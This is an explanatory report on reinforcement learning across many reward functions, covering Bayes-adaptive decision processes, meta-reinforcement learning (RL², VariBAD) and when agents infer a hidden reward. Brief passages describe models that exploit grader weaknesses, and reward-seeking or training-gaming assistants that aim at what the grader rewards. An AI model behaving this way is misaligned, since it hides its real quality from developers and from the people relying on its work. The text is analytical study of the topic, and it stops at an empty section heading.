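# Training on many reward functions: when agents learn to infer the reward instead of holding a fixed proxy

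## What it means to train on many reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts, a rule turns its behaviour into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have long used the method for games and robots, and they now also use it in the later stages of training large language models, where a single run often involves many scoring rules. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA language model, describes one reinforcement learning stage that covers mathematics, coding, search, office work, safety, chat and other tasks.

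A program trained on only one reward function can do well by pursuing something that merely accompanies a high score. If long answers happen to score well, the program can score well by writing at length, whatever the question. Such habits become less reliable when the reward function varies, because what earns a high score on one task may earn a low score on the next. Researchers study what a program trained on many reward functions learns instead, if it learns anything different.

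### Policies, episodes, rewards and graders

Most of the theory uses Markov decision processes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy for T steps from a sampled starting state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that cannot see the whole state needs a policy that depends on everything it has observed so far. Language models have such policies, since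 the next word depends on all the text before it.

For a language model, an episode is usually one prompt and one response, or one long task with many tool calls. The grader is whatever computes the reward. *Graders*, a guide to a feature OpenAI is phasing out, lists several common kinds: a comparison with a reference string, a measure of similarity to a reference text, a short Python program, and a second language model that follows written scoring instructions.

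*ReSyn* (2026), a method for producing reasoning tasks automatically, uses a simple, standard training loop. The model makes several attempts at a question, that question's own verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. Many systems also compare attempts with one another. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the attempts receive +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Roughly, the update then makes every word of the first two attempts more probable in that context and every word of the last two less probable.

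This arithmetic does not include the reason an attempt scored well. If the two good attempts were short, polite and correct, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced all three qualities together, and only further comparisons can separate them. The model also doesn't normally receive the score during the episode. Its input holds the prompt and the text so far, and the score is used afterwards in the update. Quite different policies can therefore earn a high average reward, including some that nobody intended. OpenAI warns that a model which exploits a grader's weaknesses will score highly with that grader and poorly with human experts.

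### A writing assistant with three graders

Suppose developers train a writing assistant, a language model that answers questions in prose, against three graders. The brevity grader gives high scores to short answers, the length grader to long answers, and the citation grader to answers that cite a variety of sources.

Real judges disagree along much the same lines. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' votes on pairs of answers to scientific questions with four language models' judgments of the same pairs, and estimates how far each feature of an answer shifted its chance of winning. In the larger of the two datasets, with 12,249 comparisons, length made no statistically significant difference to the human votes, but two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured the longer answer. For each standard deviation by which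 an answer had more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points with the humans and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a reward model. The number of citations had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. These are associations in votes, and the study trained no assistant on them. Still, a developer who took scores from people on some prompts and from Gemma on others would be training on two reward functions that treat length and citations differently.

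By the end, the assistant may have learned a fixed proxy, a single target that correlates with reward in training and that it pursues under every grader. Medium length is the obvious candidate. A medium answer is never the best one under the brevity grader or the length grader, but it never scores very badly under either, and an assistant that always writes one doesn't need to detect which grader is in use.

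Now suppose that the prompts contain cues, which are observations that carry information about which reward function is in force. Prompts for the brevity grader might come from a customer-service app and prompts for the citation grader from a literature-search tool. The assistant can then learn a memorising strategy, in which it stores three styles, uses the cues to recognise the grader, and applies the style that earned reward under it.

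Reward inference means using evidence available within an episode to work out which reward function is in force, and acting on the result. It is generic when it also works for reward functions the agent never met in training. On the three training graders, an assistant with this ability and an assistant with three memorised styles may write identical answers and earn identical scores, so the training curve is not enough to distinguish them. A new grader can reveal the difference. Suppose it scores answers by how easily a twelve-year-old could follow them, and the prompt shows one answer that scored well and one that scored badly. The assistant with memorised styles uses the nearest of its three, while the one that infers the reward compares the two samples, finds that they differ in vocabulary but not in length, and writes in plain words.

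The same difficulty arises in experiments. Lin and colleagues object that a method close to their own was tested mainly on environments identical to those in training, which makes it hard to distinguish learning within the context from memorising the environment. They test their own model on games it never played in training. Even success on new cases may not extend to other kinds of reward. After training on only a handful of lengths, an assistant might infer any desired length between fifty and two thousand words, yet fail with a grader that rewards humour. Claims of generic inference should therefore state the family of rewards they cover. Researchers who measure this contrast usually compare the memorising strategy with a generalising strategy, which infers the task or reward from evidence using a prior that also covers unseen cases.

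### Four ways for the reward to vary

"Many reward functions" can describe four training set-ups that put quite different demands on a policy.

With **summed rewards**, every episode receives a weighted sum of several scores. OpenAI's example is a combined grader that averages one score for a name and another for an email address. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward from a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, as Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score of response y to prompt x on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that any weighted linear combination can be rewritten as a single reward function.

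Let x be the length of the writing assistant's answer, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest allowed, and suppose that the brevity grader gives 1 − x² and the length grader gives 1 − (1 − x)². If every answer receives the average of the two scores, answers at either extreme earn 0.5 and an answer at the midpoint earns 0.75, the highest value possible. Medium length is then optimal, and the assistant has nothing to infer because the reward function is always the same.

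With **visible rewards**, each task has its own reward function, and the policy can see which task it faces. Researchers call this multi-task reinforcement learning. *Meta-World* (2019), a robotics benchmark, writes the policy as π(a|s, z), where z encodes the task's identity. If the assistant's two length graders and their frequencies stay the same, but it now sees which one will score its answer, the best policy writes the shortest answer for one grader and the longest for the other.

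For language models, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, pair each set of prompts Dₖ with its own reward function Rₖ and maximise the expected reward over all the pairs. Their mathematics reward is 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Their chat reward is a score from a separate reward model, and their instruction-following reward is the fraction of a prompt's constraints that the response meets. The prompt doesn't need a label for its task, since a mathematics problem is easy to recognise. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on another language model, describes a task identifier in the dataset that routes each prompt to the right scoring code, but this identifier is for the training software. For the policy, the important thing is how much the prompt reveals about the reward function,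 which can range from everything to nothing.

Rewards based on a new rubric for each prompt are harder to classify. Within one episode, such a reward is a sum, but the sum changes from prompt to prompt. The reward is visible if the model can see the rubric and at least partly hidden otherwise.

**Hidden rewards.** The training procedure draws a reward function for each episode and does not reveal it. Meta-reinforcement learning usually studies this setting, training an agent over a distribution of tasks so that it adapts to a new task within its own memory or context. Some methods also adapt the weights at test time. Beck and colleagues call the whole period an agent spends on one task a trial, which may contain several ordinary episodes. They also show that a trial can be treated as one long episode, in which the task's identity is a hidden part of the state and the agent observes the current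 state, its last action and its last reward. If an episode means a whole trial, the hidden reward changes between episodes and stays fixed within each. The agent also sees its rewards as they arrive, which the writing assistant so far has not.

The assistant becomes a case of this kind if it writes three drafts for an anonymous editor and sees a score after each. The editor's taste stays the same for all three drafts, and then a new editor takes over. A very low score on a long first draft still gives the assistant useful evidence about the editor's taste.

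Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021) measured that tension in *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In their toy environment, a robot starts at the centre of a square, one of the four corners is the goal, and each possible goal has a penalty zone in its own quadrant. A path that hovers over the blue goal's penalty zone earns −58 if blue is the true goal and −20 if any other goal is. Judged by reward alone, the path suits the blue task worst. But it reveals the task, and when they scored it by the return the agent earns after adapting to what it observed, blue ranked best, at −756 against −931 to −1,015 for the others. An agent that must first identify its task can therefore use a path that would be useless to an agent that only collects reward from a known task.

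**Changing rewards.** The reward function can also change during training, with one grader for the first few thousand updates and another for the next. Cai and colleagues trained one model on chat and then mathematics, and another in the opposite order. The second stage typically damaged what the model had learned in the first, and chat suffered more from later mathematics training than mathematics did from later chat training. The first stage also limited learning in the second. The model that began with mathematics finished 9.6 points behind a chat-only model on chat, while the one that began with chat finished 1.3 points behind a mathematics-only model on mathematics. In this set-up, the training algorithm adapts the model to each new reward by changing its weights. Only one reward function applies at a time, so the policy gains nothing by inferring which one it is.

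Large training runs combine these arrangements. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a smaller NVIDIA model, reports training jointly on 21 environments, then on software engineering, then on human preferences, so the mixture of rewards also changes over time. In a setup very close to the writing assistant example, the developers switched the model into a low-effort mode for 2% of the prompts, and later 1%. In that mode, the reward depends on the number of generated words as well as on correctness. The same kind of mathematics problem can therefore come with either of two reward functions, and the mode indicates which one applies.

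From here on, this report focuses on visible and hidden rewards. In both cases, one set of weights must serve several reward functions at once, and an agent that tells those functions apart may behave differently from one that does not.

### Two questions, in order

Whether training on varied reward functions teaches an agent to infer the reward is a question about ability. The writing assistant could settle on medium length, store three styles, or learn to work out what a new grader rewards. Its developers would want to know which of these outcomes their choice of graders, prompts and cues makes likely.

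An assistant that can infer an editor's taste might use that knowledge as a conscientious writer would, to produce the piece this reader needs. It might instead be reward-seeking, meaning it represents the grader and chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the related case of training-gaming, a model scores well in training because it understands the training process and aims for a high score. All of these assistants could produce the same draft, so evidence that a model can infer its reward does not by itself show how the model uses that ability.

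## When inferring the reward earns more than a fixed proxy

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that raises the average score, so its tendency to produce reward inference depends partly on how much more an agent scores by inferring the reward than by pursuing a fixed proxy. In simple cases, decision theory gives the exact difference. For some training set-ups the difference is zero, however many reward functions they contain.

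### The hidden-reward problem

With hidden rewards, the training software draws a reward function for each episode from r₁ to rₘ, choosing rᵢ with probability pᵢ. As in the experiments of Wan and colleagues, the dynamics (how actions affect the world) are the same under every reward function. The policy's only input is its history, which consists of the states so far, its own actions, any cues, and its rewards if the set-up reveals them.

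*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) represents what the agent knows about the draw as a posterior, the probability of each reward function given the history. The posterior probability of rᵢ is its prior probability pᵢ times the probability of the observed states and rewards if rᵢ were in force, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The policy's action probabilities cancel because it chose its actions without access to i.

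Humplik and colleagues also show that an optimal agent needs only the current state and this posterior, and can discard the rest of its history. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Heads then tails gives the same counts as tails then heads, so both histories lead to the same prediction for the next toss.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process makes the posterior part of the state. Each of its states is a pair (s, b), often called a hyperstate, where s is the ordinary state and b is the agent's belief, meaning its current posterior over i. The belief starts at b(i) = pᵢ. The reward for an action is the average over the belief:

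R⁺(s, b, a) = Σᵢ b(i) rᵢ(s, a)

After each action, s changes according to the usual transition probabilities and b changes by Bayes' rule. This larger process has no hidden parts, so the ordinary theory of Markov decision processes applies to it. Its best policy, called the Bayes-optimal policy, earns the highest expected return possible for an agent that doesn't know i. Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), developed computational procedures for these processes. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) traces the formulation to Martin's work in 1967.

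*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the Bayes-optimal policy reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises later returns, with no added bonus for curiosity.

### Without evidence, many rewards act as one

Suppose first that nothing the policy observes depends on i. The prompts look the same under every grader, and the scores stay hidden. The expected return of a policy π is then

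J(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

If the policy could react to evidence about i, its states and actions would follow a different distribution under each reward function. Here it has nothing to react to, so the distribution is the same for every i, and the sum over i can move inside the expectation:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ r̄(sₜ, aₜ)]

Every policy earns the same expected return from the mixture as from the mean reward r̄ = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ, so the same policies are best for both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any distribution over reward functions with bounded returns, adapting a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir.

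The best policy is the same whether r̄ is the mean of two reward functions or two million. Using more reward functions also doesn't push training towards inference. The expected return over the sampled reward functions is the same as the expected return under r̄ for every setting of the network's weights, so the gradients are the same too. Drawing a new reward function for each episode therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

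For example, the writing assistant's brevity grader gives an answer of length x a score of 1 − x², and its length grader gives it 1 − (1 − x)². If the brevity grader scores 60% of the answers and the assistant has no cue about which grader is scoring, its expected score is 0.6(1 − x²) + 0.4(1 − (1 − x)²). This is highest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.76, so the best policy is to write every answer at that length.

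If each grader accepts only its own style and gives nothing for a mixture, the best fixed policy is to always use the more common grader's style instead of compromising, even though this scores zero with the other grader.

All this assumes that training maximises expected return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies an agent that must do well under the worst reward function in a set. In an example with two actions, if the agent chooses one of them with probability x, its worst-case return is proportional to the smaller of x and 1 − x, so the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. If the two reward functions were equally likely and the agent maximised expected return, this random policy would earn no more than always taking the same action.

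*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an objective that samples several actions and scores only the best one. If there are m equally likely reward functions, each giving a reward of 1 for a different action, the only optimal policy picks uniformly among the m actions. With three reward functions and two samples, this policy finds the rewarded action with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, while repeating one action finds it with probability 1/3. Objectives like these make behaviour more varied, but the agent's choices still don't depend on which reward function applies.

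### A cue worth following

Now let the observations depend on i. A formal grader scores 60% of episodes and gives a reward of 1 for a formal answer and 0 for a casual one. A casual grader scores the other 40% and does the reverse. Without a cue about which grader is scoring, the assistant does best by always writing formally, which earns an average reward of 0.6.

Suppose each prompt opens with a formal or casual greeting that matches the grader with probability q. An assistant that copies the greeting's style earns 0.6q + 0.4q = q, so copying the style beats ignoring it only if q is greater than 0.6.

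The posteriors explain the threshold. After a casual greeting, the probability of the casual grader is

0.4q / (0.4q + 0.6(1 − q))

At q = 0.9 this is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.857, so the assistant should write casually. At q = 0.55 it is 0.22/0.49, or about 0.449. The greeting has raised the probability of a casual grader from 0.4, but the formal grader is still more likely, so the assistant should write formally.

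| Accuracy of the cue, q | Probability of the casual grader after a casual greeting | Score from following the cue | Score from always writing formally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

At q = 0.55, an optimal assistant that computed the correct posterior would write the same answers as one that never read the greeting, so training on score alone could not favour either.

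The threshold depends on the mix of graders. If both graders are equally likely, a single cue is worth following when it is more than 50% accurate. If the formal grader scored 95% of episodes, the cue would need to be more than 95% accurate. A cue that is usually wrong can be just as useful. At q = 0.1, doing the opposite of what the greeting suggested would earn 0.9.

Posteriors affect the result even if the training software never calculates them. In 1,000 episodes with q = 0.9, about 420 prompts open casually, and the casual grader scores 360 of those answers, so casual writing after a casual greeting earns an average of 0.857 in the training data. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. A network that finds the highest-scoring response to each history has to act as though it had computed the posterior, even if no part of it explicitly represents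 probabilities.

The network does need to learn how the cue relates to the reward. An agent can't infer anything about the grader from a casual greeting if it has never encountered the two together. Schwarzer and colleagues face the same difficulty with robots that infer a goal from someone's behaviour. Many combinations of goals and habits can explain the same movements, so they train on behaviour paired with known rewards.

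The proof applies the mean-reward result again after the evidence arrives. If the agent will learn nothing further, its best policy maximises the mean reward under the posterior. For an assistant facing the brevity and length graders, the best length equals the probability it currently assigns to the length grader. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, it writes at length 0.857 after a cue for length and 0.069 after a cue for brevity, and its expected score rises from 0.76 to about 0.911.

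These graders also remove the threshold, because small changes in belief now change the best answer. At q = 0.55 the best lengths are 0.449 and 0.353, while an assistant without a cue would always write at 0.4. But the gain is only about 0.002, so a developer who saw no sign of inference couldn't easily tell whether the assistant had missed the cue or the training signal had been too weak for it to learn to use the cue.

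An agent can also infer well and still use the result badly. Thompson sampling draws one possibility at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. After a casual greeting at q = 0.9, a Thompson sampler would write casually 85.7% of the time and earn about 0.755, while always writing casually would earn 0.857. Ortega and colleagues show that training a network to predict the actions of experts who know the task leads to a Thompson sampler. They train on reward instead to get the Bayes-optimal policy.

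### Five tries with visible scores

Suppose the assistant no longer sees the greeting, but writes five answers for the same grader and sees a score after each. It can write the first answer formally. If that answer scores 1, the grader prefers formal writing, and the assistant continues in that style. If it scores 0, the assistant switches to casual writing for the remaining four. This strategy earns 5 points with probability 0.6 and 4 points with probability 0.4, an average of 4.6. Always writing formally earns an average of 5 × 0.6 = 3.0.

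In the Bayes-adaptive process, the belief in the formal grader starts at 0.6 and jumps to 1 or 0 after the first score. An assistant that knew the grader from the start would earn 5 points, 0.4 more than the average for one that answers formally first and then adapts. A casual first answer would reveal just as much but lower the average to 4.4. A Thompson sampler, which picks its first style at random in proportion to the prior, would average 4.52.

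With N tries, the switching strategy earns N − 0.4 and the fixed style earns 0.6N. The difference, 0.4(N − 1), grows with each try. It is zero when there is only one try, because the score arrives too late to use. Language models are usually trained with one response and a score that goes only to the training software, so inferring the reward has no advantage unless the prompt contains a cue to it.

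The grader must also stay the same long enough for the agent to use what it learns from the scores. If the software drew a new grader independently for each of the five answers, the agent could learn nothing about the next grader from the first score, and the best possible average would fall back to 3.0. Hiding the scores would have the same effect.

Here the assistant gives up no reward by testing, because a formal first answer is also its best guess. Other agents have to give up reward to get information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a racing driver who must drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which makes the first run slower. A Bayes-optimal policy typically gets less reward early on than a policy that is given its task at the start.

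Expecting evidence about the reward can change what an agent should do even before the evidence arrives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that learns its true reward function only after a delay. Its best policy balances the return it expects before that point against the return it could earn afterwards. For example, an assistant that will soon hear an editor's opinion has a reason to keep the material it cut from the first draft, even though keeping it earns no reward in itself.

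### The conditions for inference to pay

An agent earns more by inferring the reward than by following a fixed behaviour only if the best action differs between reward functions, the cues are informative enough to change its choice, it has time to use the information, and inference gains more than it loses.

Different reward functions can still give the highest reward to the same answer. For example, a strict grader and a lenient grader might both score the correct answer highest, with the lenient one giving every answer 3 extra points. An agent that identified the grader perfectly would still have no reason to change its answer. Inference can add at most the difference between the average return of an agent that always knows the reward function and the return of the best fixed policy. That limit is 0.4 per answer for the formal and casual graders, 0.24 for the brevity and length graders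 at the same odds, and zero for the strict and lenient graders.

Cues that are each too weak to change what the assistant should write may change it when combined. Suppose that a prompt contains three independent cues, each matching the formal or casual grader with probability 0.55. If two are casual and the assistant hasn't read the third, the probability of the casual grader is still just under one half. If all three are casual, it rises to 0.549, and the assistant should write casually. This happens in only about 12% of prompts, so reading all three cues raises the average score from 0.6 to about 0.612.

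*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out how much time an agent needs for testing to be worthwhile when tests lose reward on average. The agent has T pulls to divide between two levers. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives noisy rewards whose mean is fixed within an episode and drawn anew for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. Pulling the uncertain lever loses 1 on average, so testing it is worthwhile only if its mean might be above 0 and enough pulls remain to benefit.

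If the payments had no noise, one pull would reveal the lever's mean, and Lange and Sprekeler's formula would be easy to evaluate. Testing the lever would then be worthwhile if the agent had at least 4 pulls with σ = 2, 14 with σ = 1, or 237 with σ = 0.5. Noise makes learning slower. All three versions contain infinitely many tasks, but an agent with 100 pulls should test the lever only when σ is 1 or 2. Whether to test therefore depends on how much the tasks differ, which can't be determined by counting them.

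Lange and Sprekeler conclude that an optimal agent may hard-code a behaviour either because the same action is best in nearly every task or because the agent cannot learn the better action soon enough to benefit from it. A fixed policy can therefore be optimal even when an agent with more time would gain a lot by adapting.

The reward can also include a penalty for inference. If the assistant lost c points for reading the greeting and thinking about it, following a cue of accuracy q would earn more than the fixed proxy only when q − c is greater than 0.6. The penalty would have to be below 0.3 for a cue with q = 0.9, and below 0.012 for the three weak cues. NVIDIA's low-effort training mode applies this kind of penalty to any inference that a model writes out, because the reward depends partly on the number of generated words.

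### The best policy and the trained policy

We can't tell from these calculations which policy gradient descent will find. For large problems, nobody can even compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Duff and Barto call the general problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, but simple bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts, have solutions that take relatively little computation. The general problem is hard because of the beliefs, which make the number of hyperstates grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

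Training replaces that calculation with a search over network weights, which can end at a different result. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the lowest expected loss, which they call "a very strong assumption". They write that the outcome in practice depends on the network, its memory, the optimiser and the class of tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies only if the learner reaches the global minimum of its training error and its network is flexible enough to represent the answer.

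Exploration is another obstacle. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent has trouble learning either to gather information or to use it until it can already do the other. For example, an assistant that always writes formally gains nothing from a first score of 0 unless it already tends to switch styles afterwards.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found close agreement with the optimum on small prediction and bandit tasks, but the agreement can break down where inference and a fixed choice score almost equally well. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on their two levers, near the boundary, on the side where learning is optimal. The networks differed only in their random starting points. Some explored the uncertain lever and learned from the results, while others never pulled it.

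## What meta-trained agents compute about the reward

Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks tried the uncertain lever and based their later pulls on the rewards it gave. Their weights stayed fixed during the episode, so they must have stored those results in memory. Several research groups have examined such memories, or deliberately built them, to find out whether they hold anything like a posterior over reward functions and whether they still help on unfamiliar tasks.

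### Learning with fixed weights

Two groups described much the same method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, each used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. Besides the current state of the task, the network receives its own last action and the reward that followed. RL² adds a flag that marks the end of an episode. If xₜ stands for all these inputs, hₜ for the hidden state and w for the weights, the network computes

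yₜ = f_w(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = g_w(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where yₜ sets the probability of each action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The training software draws a task and clears the hidden state.
2. The network acts on this task for K episodes. Its weights don't change, and the hidden state carries over from each episode to the next.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts w to raise the total reward over all K episodes.
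4. The software draws another task.

Suppose the assistant writes five answers for one hidden grader and sees a score after each. It writes the first answer formally, and the casual grader gives it 0. That 0 is an input at the next step, so g_w produces a different hidden state than it would have after a 1. Early in training, this difference has no useful effect. But the assistant's choices are partly random, so in some trials it writes casually after the 0 and earns up to 4 points, while in trials where it stays formal it earns nothing. The update makes casual writing more probable from that hidden state. After many such trials, the assistant changes style after a 0 even with its weights fixed.

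*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* attributes exploration to the same objective, because maximizing total reward over K episodes favours agents that learn about their task early.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a second reinforcement learning procedure inside the network, which can differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained the network. The difference is large for the assistant, whose training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps over many trials, while the learned procedure changes its writing style after one bad score.

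A transformer can do the same thing without a hidden state. Its earlier actions and rewards stay in its context, and at each new step it uses them through its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the context.

According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the two original methods performed almost as well as asymptotically optimal algorithms on simple tasks, while more complex tasks needed further work. But a high score doesn't show what the network has stored. With the formal and casual graders, an assistant that keeps its style after a 1 and changes it after a 0 scores as well as one that computes probabilities. That rule would do badly with noisy scores, because a single 0 may be bad luck.

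### The hidden states of lever-pulling networks

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 small tasks. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation from a source with unknown parameters. In the other four, it chose between two levers with noisy, unknown payouts. Only these four concern reward inference, because their hidden quantity is the reward function. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the networks on the lever tasks were trained only to maximise return.

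For each task, researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. On the lever tasks, they compared total reward, since several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Their policies varied early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

A trained network could match the optimal agent's behaviour through a different computation, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two agents' internal states. With two levers that each give a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal agent needs only four numbers, the successes and failures so far on each lever, which determine the posterior over the reward rates. The researchers reduced the trained network's hidden state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's state has, then trained a separate network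 to translate between the two. The trained network's state, once translated, was close to the optimal agent's actual state. When the optimal agent acted from the translated state, its choices also matched the trained network's.

Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks store more information than they need. For example, the order of coin tosses does not affect the optimal agent's counts, but it may affect a trained network's hidden state, because training does not penalise the network for keeping the order.

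The state comparison has a weakness on the lever tasks, where untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones. A large random network maps almost every history to a different hidden state, so a flexible translator can work out the counts from that state. Extracting a posterior from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses one. It is better evidence that the trained network's state contains the counts and that the network also makes the choices an optimal agent would make from them.

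These tasks are also very small, and Mikulik and colleagues note that training may not reach the optimal policy in more complex cases.

### Objectives that train a belief directly

On harder tasks, researchers have often added a second objective that trains the belief explicitly. Humplik and colleagues gave their agent a separate belief network and trained it with information that the agent never receives. The training software knows which task i it has drawn, so it can penalise the belief network by

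−log b(i | τ)

where τ is the agent's history and b(i | τ) is the probability that the belief network gave to the true task.

Training the belief network doesn't require anyone to calculate the correct posterior. When the greeting matches the grader 90% of the time, for example, the network can't distinguish one casual greeting from another, so it must assign the casual grader the same probability after each one. The average penalty is lowest when that probability equals the share of these prompts that the casual grader scores, which is the posterior of 0.857. Since the posterior doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the network can also learn from old episodes in which the agent behaved differently.

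Humplik and colleagues typically trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 others. Their comparison agent was a recurrent network without the extra supervision, essentially RL². On four simulated robot problems, the agent with the belief network did better than every agent that lacked supervision. In one problem, a rolling robot looks for an invisible target and receives a reward of 1 or 0 on every second step. The probability of a 1 is at most one half and falls with distance from the target, so the agent has to combine many rewards to estimate that distance.

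A belief network also lets researchers watch the inference during an episode. In an environment called Numpad, a robot must roll over tiles on a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order. The probability the network assigned to the true sequence rose rapidly whenever the robot discovered another tile. Once the robot had found that the sequence began in the lower left corner and continued to the bottom centre, the network assigned higher probability to neighbouring tiles for the third position, because every allowed sequence is contiguous. An agent can only learn this kind of structure from its training distribution. The agent still didn't generalise fully, as it trained on about 600 of the 704 possible sequences and did worse on the rest.

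Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, removed the need for task labels. Their encoder, a recurrent network, turns the history up to step t into a probability distribution qₜ over a short vector m, which represents the task. A decoder receives m and predicts the states and rewards of the whole trial, including those still to come. Training maximises

J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ, with ELBOₜ = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

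Here J is the expected return, and λ weights the second objective against it. The first term of ELBOₜ is higher when the decoder predicts the trial τ more accurately. The second term penalizes moving away from the previous step's distribution. The decoder must predict rewards in places the agent hasn't visited, so the encoder has to represent what the history implies about those places as well as what has already happened.

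VariBAD's clearest test was a 5 × 5 grid in which one hidden goal cell gives a reward of 1 and every other cell gives −0.1. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to its starting cell and the goal stays in place. As the agent moved, the decoder's predicted probability of a reward fell to zero for each cell it had visited without finding the goal. Once it found the goal, the uncertainty about the latent task variable m almost disappeared. From the second episode on, a Bayes-optimal agent collects as much reward as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD did so from the third. Posterior sampling, which applies Thompson sampling to whole tasks, needed six episodes because it guesses a goal, walks straight there and often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

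In both of these systems, the designers added an objective to produce the belief. Without its decoder and the second objective, VariBAD reduces to RL². RL² also adapted within its first episode on simulated running robots, though it learned more slowly and less stably. Reward alone can therefore teach the behaviour, and an explicit belief makes it easier to learn. Among these experiments, only Mikulik and colleagues' two-lever tasks provide evidence that reward alone also produces a posterior inside the network.

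### What a transformer keeps in memory

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied how a small transformer uses past rewards to choose an action. They gave it a record of each move and its reward from exploring a maze, followed by a current location. The transformer had to output the best next move. The mazes were 5 × 5 grids or branching trees, and each test maze represented its locations by vectors that had never appeared in training.

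On new grids, the transformer performed almost as well as possible when given a record containing a single reward. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms did worse when given the same records. The transformer also took shortcuts in over 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% for a random policy, even when the record showed only a roundabout route.

Fang and Rajan found little evidence for either of the two main explanations that reinforcement learning textbooks offer for such behaviour. One is that the transformer stores a value for each location, meaning the reward it can expect from there, and the other is that it plans a path through the remembered moves. In the trees, they could extract reliable values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a distance to guide the whole journey. The transformer also still chose correctly when they blocked its access to memories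 of the locations between its position and the goal.

On the grids, the transformer appears to assign coordinates to the locations, calculate the direction from its current position to the reward, and move that way. On the trees, it uses a different shortcut. In a tree with 127 locations, the best move is to turn into a left or right branch at only six of them, all on the path from the root to the reward. The transformer marks the remembered moves that lie on this path. If its current location appears in one of them, it takes the turn stored there, and otherwise it goes back towards the root. By the time it chooses a move, its memory holds both the reward and results calculated from it.

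An agent can infer a reward function and act on it without storing anything that looks like a list of reward functions with probabilities. Fang and Rajan's experiment is less informative about uncertainty, because once the record includes the reward, only one location for it is possible. They also trained their transformer on examples of optimal moves and supplied the exploration themselves. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to decide what to explore, and might need to store how uncertain it is.

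### New games and new families of tasks

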